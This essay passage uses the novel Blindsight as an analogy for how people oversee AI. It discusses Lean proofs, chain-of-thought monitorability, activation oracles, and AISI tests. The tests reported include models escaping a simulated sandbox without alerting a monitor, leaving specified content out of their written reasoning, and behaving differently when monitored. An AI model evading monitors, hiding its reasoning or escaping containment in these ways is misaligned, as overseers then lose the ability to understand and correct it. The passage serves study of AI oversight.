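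A formal proof can also differ from the one people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the accompanying prose proof. An AI translating prose into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. The theorem is still proved, but a mathematician who studies the prose is not studying the argument that the computer checked.

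In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes claims verified in Lean, but calls this basically an appeal to authority. He says he doesn't know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. He seems right about understanding, but some authorities are better than others. When Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, Buzzard refused to vouch for the work until he had seen it compile. His own computer ran out of memory, so he ran the check himself on a 96-core machine that Anthropic lent him. Nobody can rerun Siri's interpretive process to check his conclusions in the same way.

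But formal proof would not have helped Earth much with Rorschach. To prove that Rorschach was hostile, the crew would have needed a formal definition of hostility and a mathematical description of Rorschach, and someone would still have had to judge whether the description was accurate. The Yang–Mills reviewers could at least compare the formal theorem with a theory that physicists already knew. Most questions about the world, including whether an AI system is doing what its owners want, are more like the one about Rorschach.

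### Reading a model's written reasoning

Overseers of advanced AI fall back on watching what it does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in its *Technical primer* (2026), calls a system monitorable to the degree that people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Siri hopes the crew will be monitorable in the same sense. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have one advanced model review another's actions and chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering.

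Siri never had anything as convenient as a chain of thought. The equivalent would be James narrating her reasoning aloud all day, which would help him only if she voiced the reasoning she acted on. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring legibility, whether a person can follow the text, and coverage, whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed to reach its answer. It leaves faithfulness, whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning, to other tests. Text can be very legible without being faithful, like the dialogue Siri writes for the crew, much of which he made up.

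Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by asking the same question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the answer and the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. A model that passes may still give unfaithful reasoning in other cases, since the test only covers influences that the researchers thought to plant.

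AISI's recent tests concern a different weakness, which is that a model may not need to write its reasoning down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working, while the limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. A careful reader of Astra's written reasoning can miss a good deal, as Siri did with Cunningham, whose thinking had partly moved into machines that Siri wasn't watching.

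Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* argued that this limitation helps overseers. By December, AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when explicitly instructed to, though they had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do anything similar in ordinary use.

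In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues found that models are better able to reason without writing when their initial training has made them better at predicting text. Some changes to their architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, and training on text from other models can both make a model better able to control what it writes. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

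AISI also tested how much a monitor can learn from actions alone, which is closer to Siri's usual situation. It told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do, while a monitor checked their actions without seeing their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, against less than 15 percent for earlier models. That figure excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64 percent of all its runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. A newer model reached 32 percent. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complex actions.

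Monitoring still has some use despite these results, and AISI still considers it worthwhile. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the paper behind the post, that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Siri's confidence that surfaces are enough depended on how much his subjects revealed, and AI models are revealing less, at least on these measures.

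### Training a translator

Researchers can look below the surface of a language model. When the model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which anyone running it can record. These numbers mean little to a reader on their own, so Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. They call these translators activation oracles.

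Their main illustration uses a model trained to play Taboo, in which it had to make the user guess a secret word, "tree", without saying it. Given the model's activations, the oracle revealed both the aim of the game and the word. Because the secret came from the model's training, the researchers could check the oracle's answer against it. They also tested oracles on tasks very different from their training tasks, and found that even narrowly trained oracles could generalise well and that more varied training consistently improved them.

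An activation oracle resembles Siri in that it has learned from examples how to turn patterns into sentences, but can't give a trustworthy account of how it does so, any more than Siri could account for his 82 percent. It can also be right for the wrong reason. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a problem, text inversion, in which the oracle uses the activations to reconstruct the text the model was reading and then answers from that text. Siri could have done much the same with James by reading her transcript and reporting what was probably on her mind.

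This makes a high score hard to interpret. In Taboo, for example, if the model has described something tall with leaves and bark, anyone who reads the conversation can guess the word. A fair test would measure how much better the oracle does than a reader who has the same text but no activations. The standard training may make this problem worse, because one of its tasks is to predict the words before or after a stretch of activations, which is close to practice in text inversion. *Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes better training conversations and giving the oracle activations from several layers of the model at once, but presents these as a partial remedy.

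### Opening, copying and rerunning

The comparison with Siri fails here because researchers can check such a translator in ways that weren't available to him. They can open the model, copy it, and run the copy again with one thing changed. Siri couldn't wake the same James twice, once with the worry about Rorschach and once without it, to see whether his reading changed.

Suppose researchers train 100 models to keep a secret and another 100 without one, then ask an oracle which models have secrets. If it reports a secret in 90 of the first group and 30 of the second, its report is three times as likely when there is a secret as when there isn't:

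P(report | secret) / P(report | no secret) = 0.9 / 0.3 = 3

Earth needed this kind of ratio to weigh Siri's conviction, but had no way to estimate it. If only one model in a hundred outside the laboratory had a secret, a report from this oracle would raise the probability that a model had one from 1 percent to about 3 percent, so most of the oracle's alarms would be false.

Observing people can change how they behave, and Siri made this worse whenever he asked a question. Copies also solve this problem for AI researchers. An oracle can read recorded activations without disturbing the model that produced them. 凤凰网 reports that AISI found models sometimes behave differently depending on whether a monitor is present. Researchers can look for this by running the same model with and without a monitor, whereas Bates had no such way to find out how she behaved when Siri was away.

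But researchers can have access to the numbers without knowing what they mean. They can score an oracle on secrets that somebody planted, but they have to hope it works as well on a goal that emerged in training without anyone intending it. An oracle trained on planted secrets could fail on such a goal, as Siri failed on Sarasti's holograms, and results from the hundred models with a secret word would not reveal the problem beforehand.
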